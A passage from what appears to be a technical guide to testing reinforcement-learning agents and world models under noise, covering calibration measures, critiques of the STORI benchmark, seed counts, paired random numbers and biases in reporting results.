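Neither end of the RRLS scale is set by an oracle, so the scores do not show how much of the loss was avoidable. As in the earlier car example, an agent with memory can infer a fixed mass during the episode. Ni and colleagues found that this can help even in the worst case. On a HalfCheetah with hidden density and friction, their recurrent agent, trained only for average return, did better in the worst 10 per cent of test conditions than MRPO, a method designed for worst-case performance.

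Robust-Gymnasium offers the widest choice, including an adversary controlled by a large language model, which receives the current state and reward and then sends the agent a false state. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that current algorithms often performed poorly in difficult tasks even when the disturbance affected only the observations, only the actions or only the environment. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young projects that few researchers have adopted.

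Testers who use Robust-Gymnasium should check how it calculates rewards. In its mathematical description, the reward depends on the true state and the executed action, so observation noise cannot lower the reward directly, but action noise can if the task penalises large commands. Noise in the reward that the agent observes can affect what the agent learns, but it has no effect on a finished policy that doesn't receive the reward as an input.

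## Measuring predicted uncertainty directly

A good score is weak evidence that an agent's world model predicts the right range of outcomes. In a simulator, a tester can check the predictions directly by returning to the same state many times and recording what happens each time.

### Repeating one action from one state

The tester lets the agent run for a while, then saves the simulator's state and the internal state of the agent's model. They restore the simulator 1,000 times, issuing the same action each time, and record a quantity such as the cart's position one step later. The model then predicts that quantity from its saved internal state. If the model can only produce samples, the tester draws 1,000 of them. When the noise is normally distributed, the measured standard deviation has a typical error of about 2 per cent with 1,000 repeats and 7 per cent with 100.

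A random number generator produces the same sequence from the same seed, so if the program restores the seed along with the state, all 1,000 outcomes will be identical, as if there were no noise. The plangym library, which can save and restore Atari games, has a setting for whether to copy the emulator's seed. The program must still restore everything else that affects the noise, such as the previous action if actions are sticky.

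When part of the state is hidden, the tester should redraw that part from the exact belief before each repeat. In the earlier example of a cart in a hidden wind, restoring the state also restores the wind's direction, so the outcomes have a variance of only 0.8. The correct prediction at the start of an episode has a variance of 1.8, so a tester who expected 0.8 would wrongly conclude that a perfect model was too uncertain.

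### Four measures of a predicted spread

Suppose the repeats give the outcomes y₁ to yₙ, and the model predicts a probability density p. The average log-likelihood is

(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ)

Log-likelihood is higher when the model gives more probability to the outcomes that occur. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the model's interval for a stated probability, such as 90 per cent. The variance ratio is the predicted variance divided by the observed variance, and should be close to 1.

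A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the model predicts the true probabilities. Log-likelihood is one such rule. Another is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent samples from the model and y is the outcome. Lower scores are better. The CRPS can be computed from samples alone, so it suits models that don't provide a density.

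For example, three models predict the cart's next position. All three predict the mean correctly, but only the second also predicts the motor noise's standard deviation of 0.3.

| Predicted standard deviation | Mean squared error | Variance ratio | Coverage of the 90% interval | Average log-likelihood | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 42% | −3.12 | 0.196 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 90% | −0.21 | 0.169 |
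| 0.6 | 0.09 | 4.00 | 99.9% | −0.53 | 0.197 |

Mean squared error, a common measure of prediction quality, is the same for all three. Log-likelihood penalises the overconfident model much more than the underconfident one, while the CRPS gives them almost equal scores. A few surprising outcomes can also dominate the log-likelihood. If the cart lands 0.9 units from the predicted mean, the first model's log-likelihood for that outcome alone is −39.

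Average coverage can be correct even when coverage is wrong in every state. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in half of the states and 0.5 in the other half, and a model predicts 0.39 everywhere. Its 90 per cent interval contains nearly every outcome in the low-noise states and 80 per cent in the high-noise states, for an average of about 90 per cent. The tester should therefore calculate coverage separately for states with different amounts of noise.

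A prediction can also have the correct mean and variance but the wrong shape. Suppose the ball from the earlier example is 1 unit to the left or right of the centre, with equal probability. A normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 has a variance ratio of 1, but it puts 38 per cent of its probability within half a unit of the centre, where the ball never is.

Sedlmeier, Kölle and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models*, studied how to detect such cases in a world model that predicts a weighted mixture of normal distributions. They masked the player's actions in CoinRun, a platform game without randomness, to create transitions with several possible outcomes. One simple measure is how evenly the model spreads its weights over the components. This measure fails if two equally weighted components are identical, because the mixture then looks as if it had two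 peaks but has only one. Sedlmeier and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure that also depends on how much the components differ.

### Comparing samples with known probabilities

If the outcomes are discrete and the tester knows their true probabilities pᵢ, the total variation distance is a simple measure of calibration:

TV = ½ · Σ |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ|

where p̂ᵢ is the share of the model's samples with outcome i. It is the fraction of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.

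Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, used this measure in a small game modelled on Pac-Man, with three ghosts that move at random. They compared four world models that predict the next image. Two are categorical models, which choose each patch of the image from a fixed list, and two are continuous models, which generate colour values by refining random noise. One model of each kind generates the patches in sequence, and the other works on the whole image over several rounds. Parisot and colleagues selected 232 situations in which they could calculate the exact probability of every arrangement of the ghosts, and drew 32 predictions from each model for each situation.

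The table compares these distances with the percentage of generated sequences still free of violations of the game's rules, averaged over 64 steps. These percentages come from a separate experiment with slightly more training.

| Model, with random sampling | Sequences without violations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical, in sequence | 74% | 0.30 |
| Categorical, whole image | 80% | 0.67 |
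| Continuous, in sequence | 47% | 0.33 |
| Continuous, whole image | 19% | 0.34 |

The model that broke the rules least often predicted by far the least accurate probabilities. It fills in the patches it is most confident about first, which may favour common outcomes too strongly, although the paper does not establish the cause. Always choosing the most likely patch raised the first model's share of valid sequences from 74 to 97 per cent. But the model then predicts only one future, and with eight equally likely outcomes its total variation distance would be 0.875.

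Part of each distance in the table is sampling noise. With 32 samples, even a perfect model would have an average distance of 0.18 if there were 8 equally likely outcomes, and 0.36 if there were 27. The paper therefore also plots the distance expected from a perfect model. Without that reference, a reader could mistake a distance of 0.30 for serious miscalibration.

In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six commercial and open video generators. For each of nine scenes, such as a thrown die or a ball falling through rows of pegs, each model produced 32 videos from the same opening image and text prompt. A separate AI model identified the outcome from the last frame. The ball should land in the middle slot 24.6 per cent of the time, but most models sent it there much more often. For the die, the distance between the results from Google's Veo 3.1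 and those expected from a fair die was 0.83, the same as for a model that always shows one face.

Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The other 16 may be miscalibrated too, because 32 videos are enough to detect only large errors. Good calibration in one scene didn't guarantee good calibration in others. For example, HappyHorse-1.0 sent a ball down each side of a fork equally often, but its distance for the die was 0.80. These models take no actions, so the results are limited evidence about control agents, but the differences between scenes show why a tester should check calibration in the task of interest.

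### Predictions in a learned latent space

Many world models predict a latent state rather than predicting positions or images directly. A latent state is a list of numbers that the model has learned to use as its internal description of the situation. These numbers have no physical units, and their meaning can change from one training run to the next, so a predicted variance of 0.2 in one of them can't be compared with the variance of a cart's position.

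The tester could instead convert each real outcome into a latent state with the model's own encoder and compare it with the prediction. This tests whether the model is self-consistent, but the encoder may leave out the random parts of the outcome. *StarWM* (2026) explains that DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, can learn to ignore unpredictable parts of the image if representing them adds more to the training loss than better image reconstruction removes. If DreamerV3 ignored the ball in the cup task, its latent predictions could match the encoded outcomes perfectly while containing no information about where the ball might go.

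DreamerV3's training also has an allowance, called free nats, below which mismatches between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image add no penalty. Small errors in the predicted spread may therefore persist however long training lasts.

A better test translates the predictions into a physical quantity. The tester samples many latent states, decodes each into an image, and measures the ball's position. Alternatively, the tester can train a small network to estimate the ball's position from the latent state. This network's errors could be mistaken for predicted spread, so the tester should measure them on latent states inferred from real images. *Biased Dreams* (2026) uses a physical reference for epistemic uncertainty. It trains five networks to predict the next latent state and compares their disagreement with errors in the predicted readings of a robot's own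 body.

For predictions several steps ahead, the samples must all start from the same belief. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) infers DreamerV3's latent state once, copies it 500 times, and replays the same actions in each copy, drawing new random states at every step. It compares the real sequence with the average of the 500 predictions and with the single prediction that matches it best. Neither comparison measures calibration, because averaging merges separate possibilities into one, and the best of 500 samples can match well just because the model predicts a very wide range of outcomes. All 500 samples can instead be used to calculate coverage or the CRPS.

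Successive prediction errors within an episode are also correlated, so 100 episodes of 1,000 steps provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent tests. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) therefore treats each trajectory as one unit. It uses separate calibration trajectories to set the size of a region around the prediction so that the region includes the real latent state with a chosen probability. This guarantee applies only to what the encoder represents.

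### The STORI benchmark

STORI, the benchmark of modified Atari games mentioned earlier, reports both scores and direct tests of world models. Barsainyan and colleagues trained DreamerV3 and STORM, an agent whose world model is a transformer, for 100,000 steps on each version of four games. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and tested each agent over 100 episodes.

The five types of uncertainty are random actions, random events, changing rules, the need to infer the state from images, and hidden information. The unmodified game covers the fourth type. In the random-action versions, the simulator replaces the agent's action with a random one 30 per cent of the time. The other settings differ between games.

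| Game | Random event | Hidden information | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A hit on a block doesn't count (25% of hits) | A: most of the ball's path; B: left half of the screen (75% of the time); C: all but a random circle | Version A begins after 300 steps |
| Boxing | The two boxers swap colours (0.1% of steps) | A: score and clock; B: right half of the screen (75% of the time); C: the opponent (70% of the time) | Version C begins after 300 steps |
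| Gopher | A hole isn't filled and earns nothing (30% of attempts) | Everything underground | Hidden information switches on or off every 600 steps |
| BankHeist | The player is teleported to another city (0.1% of steps) | City blocks (75% of frames) | Hidden information switches on or off every 600 steps |

The next table shows the average scores. Where a game has three versions with hidden information, the scores are in the order A, B, C.

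| Game and agent | Unmodified | Random actions | Random events | Changing rules | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DreamerV3 | 60.7 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 10.7, 3.6, 1.9 |
| Breakout, STORM | 24.2 | 9.2 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 12.1, 6.5, 4.0 |
| Boxing, DreamerV3 | 84.2 | 39.3 | 43.0 | 42.2 | 86.9, 61.7, 56.5 |
| Boxing, STORM | 86.2 | 29.5 | 54.7 | 22.4 | 85.2, 45.4, 52.7 |
| Gopher, DreamerV3 | 3,235 | 1,137 | 11,334 | 2,191 | 1,521 |
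| Gopher, STORM | 3,812 | 1,304 | 951 | 2,315 | 936 |
| BankHeist, DreamerV3 | 562 | 198 | 664 | 683 | 850 |
| BankHeist, STORM | 1,016 | 128 | 468 | 268 | 43 |

Random actions lowered every score by at least half. Other comparisons between columns are risky, because the modifications differ in how much they lower the highest possible score. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu give the example of Breakout, where cancelled hits lower even a perfect player's score, in *Toward a Unified Benchmark and Taxonomy of Stochastic Environments*, an earlier version of the paper with two seeds. They recommend comparing agents within one modified game.

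The later paper's text is also inconsistent with its results. It says that random events reduced Breakout scores to 15 per cent of the baseline, but the scores above work out to 23 per cent for DreamerV3 and 68 per cent for STORM. In the same game, both agents did better when version A began after 300 steps than when it applied throughout. The paper suggests that they may have adapted to the timing, but they also had 300 steps of the normal game in which to score.

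Modifying the game raised DreamerV3's average in five cases. In Boxing, hiding the score and clock raised it slightly, perhaps because the model had fewer irrelevant details to learn. In Gopher, random events more than tripled it, but the reported spread was ±14,761. Two runs near 2,800 and one near 28,000 would produce that average and spread. Barsainyan and colleagues attribute the Gopher result to a quirk in how the modification cancels rewards, so it isn't evidence that DreamerV3 copes with randomness.

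The other three increases were in BankHeist. According to the Farama Foundation's *BankHeist* page, the player drives a getaway car through maze-like cities, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Entering a new city refills the tank. DreamerV3 stayed near the city gates, robbed nearby banks and moved on to the next city, which let it avoid most of the effects of the modifications. STORM explored the cities more widely, and its score fell from 1,016 to 43 when the city blocks were hidden.

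DreamerV3's 850 points in that version are therefore weak evidence that it can navigate streets it can't see. The increase from 562 in the unmodified game may also be chance, since the spreads were ±321 in that game and ±514 in the modified one. Watching where the agent drives in the unmodified game would show whether it stays near the gates because of the hidden blocks or plays that way anyway.

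### What STORI's variance test measured

To test the world models directly, Barsainyan and colleagues repeated one action for 1,000 steps in BankHeist, with and without random teleports. Teleports raised the variance of the recorded game states by 299 in the DreamerV3 run and 324 in the STORM run, but the models' predicted variance rose by only 0.005 and 0.012, respectively. They conclude that both models greatly underestimate the randomness.

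The test doesn't support this conclusion. With a teleport probability of 0.001 per step, 1,000 steps contain one teleport on average and have a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. The large increases suggest that each run contained at least one, but one or two teleports give very little information about how often they occur.

More importantly, the variance along a run is not the spread of the next step. Suppose one teleport happens halfway through the run and changes the recorded quantity by 35 units. The variance along the run is then

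0.5 × 0.5 × 35² = 306

which is similar to the reported increases. But before each step, the chance of a teleport is only 0.001, so teleports add just

0.001 × 0.999 × 35² = 1.2

to the variance of the next value. A perfectly calibrated model would raise its predicted variance by 1.2, and this test would still show a gap of about 305.

The models' actual increases are well below 1.2, so the models may underestimate the chance of a teleport. But this comparison depends on the assumed 35 units. It also requires the game's variance and the model's variance to refer to the same quantity on the same scale, which the paper's description does not establish.

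The paper also concludes that the models underestimate variance "by 300×". This is based on figures of 300.34 for DreamerV3 and 325.21 for STORM, in a column labelled as a difference. The arithmetic confirms that label. DreamerV3's figure is 1.25 in the unmodified game, and the increase of 299.09 is exactly how much more the game's variance rose than the model's. A difference of 300 does not determine the ratio unless one of the variances is known. The game's variance would be 4 times the model's if the model's were 100, and 301 times if it were 1.

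A better test would restore one state 20,000 times, which should produce about 20 teleports, then draw 20,000 predictions from the model and count how many show a different city. Average log-likelihood would be a poor substitute because a model that puts the chance of a teleport at 0.0001 instead of 0.001 is wrong by a factor of ten but loses only 0.0014 per step on average. Raising the teleport probability to 0.05 and retraining the agents would greatly reduce the number of samples the test needs. It would also give the models more teleports to learn from, since 100,000 training steps contain only about 100 at the original rate.

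### What STORI's hidden-information test measured

Barsainyan and colleagues also tested whether the models predict worse when they start from an image in which the city blocks are hidden. They used six cases, combining three actions with two kinds of next image. For each case, they calculated the negative log-likelihood of the next image after a clear start and after an obscured one. This value is higher when the model gave the image a lower probability. The table gives the obscured value minus the clear one, calculated from the paper's detailed results. A positive number means hiding the blocks made the prediction worse.

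| Action | Blocks in the next image | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Visible | −0.36 | −4.93 |
| Forward | Visible | 0.31 | −3.22 |
| Reverse | Visible | 0.41 | −6.07 |
| None | Hidden | 6.02 | −1.38 |
| Forward | Hidden | 1.07 | 1.32 |
| Reverse | Hidden | −0.56 | −5.65 |
| Average | | 1.15 | −3.32 |

The paper concludes from the averages that DreamerV3's model is more brittle than STORM's when information is missing. But DreamerV3's average depends almost entirely on one case, the 6.02. The other five average 0.17. Even with that case included, the standard error of the average is 1.0, so the result is compatible with no effect.

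STORM's differences are more consistent, with five of six below zero, but they don't indicate robustness. Extra information cannot make a calibrated model's predictions worse on average, so if STORM really predicts better with less information, it is using the visible blocks badly. The six cases may also be unrepresentative, since they all involve the same few positions in the game. Testing several hundred starting positions, with next images sampled as often as they occur in play, would give a much more reliable answer.

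Barsainyan and colleagues also found that prediction loss rose about sevenfold for DreamerV3 and fivefold for STORM when the rules of BankHeist switched during an episode. Some of this increase is unavoidable because the city blocks appear and disappear at random after the switch. The loss of a model trained only on the version with hidden blocks would show how much of it is unavoidable.

### Testing aleatoric and epistemic estimates separately

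The measures above apply to the total spread of a prediction. Some agents also report how much of their uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic, and a correct total does not show that this division is right. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed four requirements for such estimates:

- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains in one environment.
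- It should be higher in environments very unlike the training environment.
- An agent that explores according to its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that explores according to its aleatoric uncertainty.
- The agent guided by epistemic uncertainty should also do better in changed environments.

One study added four methods of estimating uncertainty to DQN and tested them on cart-pole, a two-link pendulum and a lunar lander, with five runs each. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and compares the results, while an ensemble compares several networks. Deep kernel learning and PostNet both relate a new situation to those seen in training, but deep kernel learning doesn't separate uncertainty due to randomness from uncertainty due to limited training. All four methods estimate uncertainty about the agent's future reward, not about the next state, which is what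 a world model predicts.

Only PostNet's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell during training; the other methods' estimates rose or failed to settle. When Charpentier and colleagues replaced the observations with pure noise, PostNet and deep kernel learning reliably produced high epistemic uncertainty estimates, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Disturbed actions were the hardest change for all the methods to detect, so in tests with action noise, an agent may show no sign that its motors have become unreliable.

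The three methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty learned faster, and earned more reward in disturbed environments, when the agent acted on samples from the epistemic distribution rather than the aleatoric one. This is reasonable evidence that the two estimates differ, but it doesn't show that the aleatoric estimate has the right size. Acting on aleatoric samples adds random variation to the agent's choices, and almost any such variation could slow learning.

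A tester can check the size of the predicted uncertainty by varying the noise and the amount of data independently. If a model learns the cart's average response to one command from n examples, with motor noise of standard deviation σ, the aleatoric variance is σ² and the epistemic variance of the estimated average is about σ²/n.

| Motor noise σ | Examples n | Correct aleatoric variance | Correct epistemic variance |
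|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| 0.3 | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |

Tripling the noise raises both the aleatoric and epistemic variances ninefold, because noisier examples are also less informative. The two estimates can therefore rise together with noise even when they are correctly separated. Varying the amount of data distinguishes them. With a hundred times as many examples, the epistemic estimate should fall to about a hundredth of its value, while the aleatoric estimate should stay the same.

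## How many runs are needed and how to summarise them

Two equally good agents rarely get the same score in a noisy task. A tester therefore needs to know how much scores vary by chance, and whether more test episodes or more training runs would reduce that variation.

### Where the variation comes from

The training seed determines the network's initial weights and affects what the agent experiences in training, so each seed produces a different policy. A trained policy's return also varies between episodes, because the starting state and the tester's added noise differ and the policy may choose some actions at random.

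If a tester trains S seeds and runs each resulting policy for E episodes, the variance of the overall average is

Var = σ_B² / S + σ_W² / (S·E)

The between-seed variance σ_B² measures how much the policies' true average returns differ, and the within-seed variance σ_W² measures how much one policy's return varies between episodes. For example, σ_B might be 100 points and σ_W 300.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error of the average |
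|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 62 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 47 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 45 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 26 |

With five seeds and a standard deviation of 100 between seeds, the standard error can't fall below 100/√5 = 44.7, so going from 100 to 1,000 episodes per seed barely reduces it. Spreading 500 episodes over 20 seeds instead of five cuts the standard error almost in half. Treating 500 episodes from five seeds as 500 independent results would give a standard error of 14, less than a third of the correct value.

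Added noise usually raises both terms. The within-seed term rises because each episode has different disturbances. For the SAC policies that Flageat and colleagues trained on a four-legged robot, an episode's return was typically 1.7 points from the median when only the starting state varied, compared with 119 points under action noise. The between-seed term rises because noise also changes what each agent learns from. One agent may fall early in training and then avoid a fast gait that another masters.

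Suppose σ_B was 60 and σ_W was 50 before the tester added noise, so that five seeds with 100 episodes each gave a standard error of 27. The noisy task needs 15 seeds to reach the same standard error, so a seed count copied from a paper on the standard task will often be too small.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

If two agents have independent and equally variable scores, the difference between their averages has twice the variance of either. To detect a true difference Δ in 80 per cent of experiments, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each agent needs about

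S = 15.7 · (σ_B² + σ_W²/E) / Δ²

seeds. In the noisy example with 100 episodes per seed, this is 18 seeds for a difference of 100 points and 69 for a difference of 50. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the late stages of training a model, makes the same calculation for a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. A gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds to establish, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. (Testing whether noise widens the gap between two methods takes more still, because it compares two differences.)

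*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured the sources of variation in a small grid world where the agent has to find a ball while seeing only part of the map. The study trained a recurrent agent and a memoryless one with 30 seeds each, then tested every finished policy three more times on the same 64 maps. Evaluation noise accounted for only a quarter of the variance in the gap between the agents. Detecting a 5-point gap in success rate would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per policy and 36 with three.

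The same study recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task by reaching a set success rate during training. This yes-or-no verdict was 76 per cent evaluation noise. Reducing scores to pass or fail therefore increases the number of runs needed, as detecting a 10-point gap in the verdict would take 93 seeds, compared with 11 for the success rate itself.

Using a fixed set of maps or starting states also limits how far the results generalise. In this experiment, 21 seeds were enough to estimate the gap to within 5 points on the 64 test maps. Estimating it as precisely for new maps would take 178 seeds, and adding maps would be better than adding seeds.

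Running more seeds does not correct a misinterpreted result. The recurrent agent's 25-point lead came mainly from counting steps, which helped because the reward shrank with time and episodes had a fixed limit, but it could easily have been read as a clear benefit of memory. In a follow-up test on new maps, a memoryless network of the same size scored within 3.3 points of the recurrent agent when given the current time step as an input. Testers who use a memoryless agent as a floor should consider giving it the time step.

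The variance estimate is unreliable when there are few seeds. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends t·s/√S on either side of the average, where s is the standard deviation of the seeds' scores and S is the number of seeds. The value of t is 4.3 for three seeds, the number STORI used, and 2.3 for ten. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained its baselines with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The interval extended about 90 per cent of the average score on either side with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. A tester who stops as soon as the interval looks narrow will therefore sometimes stop too early.

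### Giving every agent the same noise

Testers can often save episodes by pairing, which means giving every agent the same starting states and noise sequences. The variance of the difference between two returns is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B)

If both agents tend to do badly in the same episodes, their results have positive covariance, and much of the shared noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that when the two results have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing gives the same precision as 1/(1 − ρ) times as many unpaired runs. Pairing has no benefit when the correlation is zero, and is worse than using separate noise when it is negative.

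The linear cart from the earlier sections is an ideal case for shared noise. If one controller removes 0.618 of the distance to the target at each step and another removes 0.5, their average costs under motor noise of standard deviation 0.3 are 0.146 and 0.150. Detecting this difference takes about 540 episodes of 100 steps per controller with separate noise, but about 14 with shared noise. With shared noise, the two controllers' episode costs have a correlation of 0.98, because the same disturbance pushes both carts the same way and both soon recover.

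Pairing helps less when the agents' paths separate. If one robot falls off a ledge at step 30 and the other doesn't, later disturbances no longer affect them in the same way. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studied an intermediate case, in which a language-model agent uses office software that fails at random. The sequence of failures explained 33 to 38 per cent of the variance in reward before training and 44 to 53 per cent afterwards. Pairing two attempts removes this share from the variance of their difference. At 50 per cent, pairing reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of attempts would.

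Sharing training seeds between two agents may not make the comparison any more precise. Reveron-Fonseca's two agents used the same 30 seeds, and their scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the scores were independent, the differences would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²) = 12.0. The published confidence interval for the gap implies almost exactly this value, so sharing seeds added practically no precision. Sharma found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between training runs in an economic simulator, but those runs used the same learning algorithm and differed only in whether the simulated government could pay a basic income, so they had much more in common than runs of different types of agent do.

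Pairing the test episodes therefore replaces extra episodes, but not extra seeds. In the example with five seeds and 100 episodes each, the difference between two agents has a standard error of 66. Even if pairing removed all within-seed variance, the standard error would still be 63.

The pairing can also break by accident. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain that if a simulation draws all its random numbers from one generator, a single extra draw shifts every later one. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two networks of different sizes that need different numbers of random draws for their initial weights, so the agents start in different places despite having the same seed. Separate generators for the agent and the environment prevent this.

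For motor noise, the simplest method is to generate the whole noise sequence before the episode starts, so that the disturbance at step 50 is the same whatever the agent has done. Each training seed should have its own set of sequences, and all agents should be tested on the same set for a given seed. If every seed uses the same 100 sequences, any peculiarity of those sequences affects all the seeds and doesn't average out.

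### Summarising results across tasks

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how far published rankings depend on luck. They trained five agents 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the results. Papers on this benchmark usually used three to five runs and reported the median score across games. These medians varied so much that DER may be a better agent than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Even two sets of 100 runs of the same agent could have medians that differed by 20 per cent.

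They recommend three tools. The interquartile mean pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It detected improvements with far fewer runs than the median required. A stratified bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty in the summary. To calculate it, a program draws new sets of runs with replacement within each task, recalculates the summary thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. If two agents' profiles cross, the better choice depends on which scores matter to the user.

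Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to nine agents on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and found that the agents' intervals overlapped heavily. Most agents did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to outperform.

The bootstrap intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The problem is worse in a test with a single task, because there are no other tasks to pool. With three runs, a resample has a 1/27 (3.7 per cent) chance of containing only the lowest score, which is more than the 2.5 per cent the interval leaves out at each end. The "95 per cent" interval therefore runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetrically distributed, all three fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75 per cent of the time.

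In noisy tasks, the interquartile mean may also discard the failures that the tester is looking for. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of DQN's training runs on a simple navigation task did very badly. At that rate, there is a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten runs include none of these failures, and about 30 runs were needed for a good estimate of the average. Patterson and colleagues consider the interquartile mean most useful for combining many tasks, some of them trivial or impossible. For a single modified task, it is better to report the ordinary mean with its interval and plot the score of every seed.

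### When an average hides failures

Flageat and colleagues use an example to show how an average can hide variation in a single policy's performance. One robot cooks a superb breakfast on 85 per cent of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, while another cooks a decent breakfast every day. Both have the same average return, but most people would prefer the second robot.

They propose measuring a policy's spread by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of its returns from their own median. To compare policies, they subtract a multiple of the MAD from the average:

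lower confidence bound = average − α · MAD

The tester chooses α according to how much consistency matters, and α = 0 gives the ordinary average. On the four-legged robot with action noise, SAC averaged 6,752 points with a MAD of 119. An evolution strategy, which learns by randomly varying the policy's parameters, averaged 4,349 with a MAD of 0.87. SAC ranks higher only when α is below about 20. The paper also reports results at α = 2,000, where SAC's score is about −232,000. Because the ranking depends on α, the tester should choose it before seeing the results.

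The MAD was designed to resist outliers, so it detects rare failures poorly. The table shows three hypothetical policies that all average 850 points.

| Policy | MAD | 5% quantile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed, standard deviation 20 | 13 | 817 | 809 |
| 1,000 points, but 0 in 15% of episodes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 876 points, but 0 in 3% of episodes | 0 | 876 | 351 |

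The two policies that sometimes fail completely have a MAD of zero, because more than half of their returns are identical. With any positive α, the lower confidence bound would rank both above the steady policy, even at a failure rate like that of the robot that burns the eggs. The 5 per cent quantile, the value below which the worst 5 per cent of returns lie, shows the second policy's failures but not the third's. The average of the worst 5 per cent of returns shows both.

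A tester should report one of these lower-end measures when a failure would do more harm than the lost reward suggests, for example by breaking the robot. These measures need many episodes. With 100 episodes, the worst 5 per cent is only five episodes, and seeing no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. If there were no failures in 1,000 episodes, that limit would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

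It also matters whether the failures are spread evenly over the seeds. A 15 per cent failure rate could mean that every policy fails occasionally, or that three of 20 training runs never learned the task. In the second case, the user could test the policies and discard the bad ones.

Short time limits can hide failures. Patterson and colleagues trained one algorithm on Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point per step until it gets out of a valley. They used time limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits made the average look better and the runs look more alike, because a stuck agent lost fewer points before time ran out.

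### Choices that bias the comparison

Suppose two agents are equally good at five noise levels, and the tester measures each difference with a standard error of 66 points. The largest difference in favour of the tester's preferred agent will average 77 points, and there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the five differences is significant at the 5 per cent level. A tester who chooses which noise level to report after seeing the scores can therefore report a significant difference when the agents are equally good. Requiring a 1 per cent significance level for each of the five comparisons, known as the Bonferroni correction, reduces the overall risk to about 5 per cent. Alternatively, the tester can use the first experiment to choose a noise level and then repeat that comparison with new seeds.

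Plans written in advance limit this freedom too. Sakib also tested whether pairing helps during training, and registered beforehand that it would count as a success only if it improved the learning curve by 0.03 on average and on every seed. The average improvement was 0.037, but one of the three seeds got slightly worse, so the test failed. The final success rate was 5.1 points higher with pairing, which would have been a more favourable result to report. Reveron-Fonseca went further and kept the maps for the final comparison sealed until the analysis was fixed.

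Reporting the best score an agent reached during training causes a similar bias, which grows with noise. If a tester evaluates an unchanging policy 20 times, for ten episodes each, the best result will exceed the true average by about 30 points when σ_W is 50 and by about 177 when it is 300. The practice therefore favours agents with more variable returns. Agarwal and colleagues found that when DER was also scored by its best result during training, it far exceeded the published score of its rival CURL. CURL had looked better than DER only because the two papers measured scores differently.

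Unequal tuning can have even larger effects. In CRAX, changing the limit on how far the policy can move in each update raised three methods' scores on one task from between 25 and 34 points to about 81, enough to overtake a fourth method. If a tester tunes a new agent in the noisy task but runs the other agent with settings chosen for the task without added noise, they could mistake a gain from tuning for better handling of uncertainty. The tester should try the same number of settings for both agents in the noisy task.

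In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) sampled random settings for every method, about 27,000 training runs in all, and reported the whole range of scores. They centred the search on the best settings for standard SAC, which favours the baseline over their own variants. When they tested settings chosen on other tasks, their best variant kept about 75 per cent of its peak score on tasks with continuous actions, while PPO lost more than half. Settings carried over from a calm task to a noisy one may likewise suit one agent much better than another.

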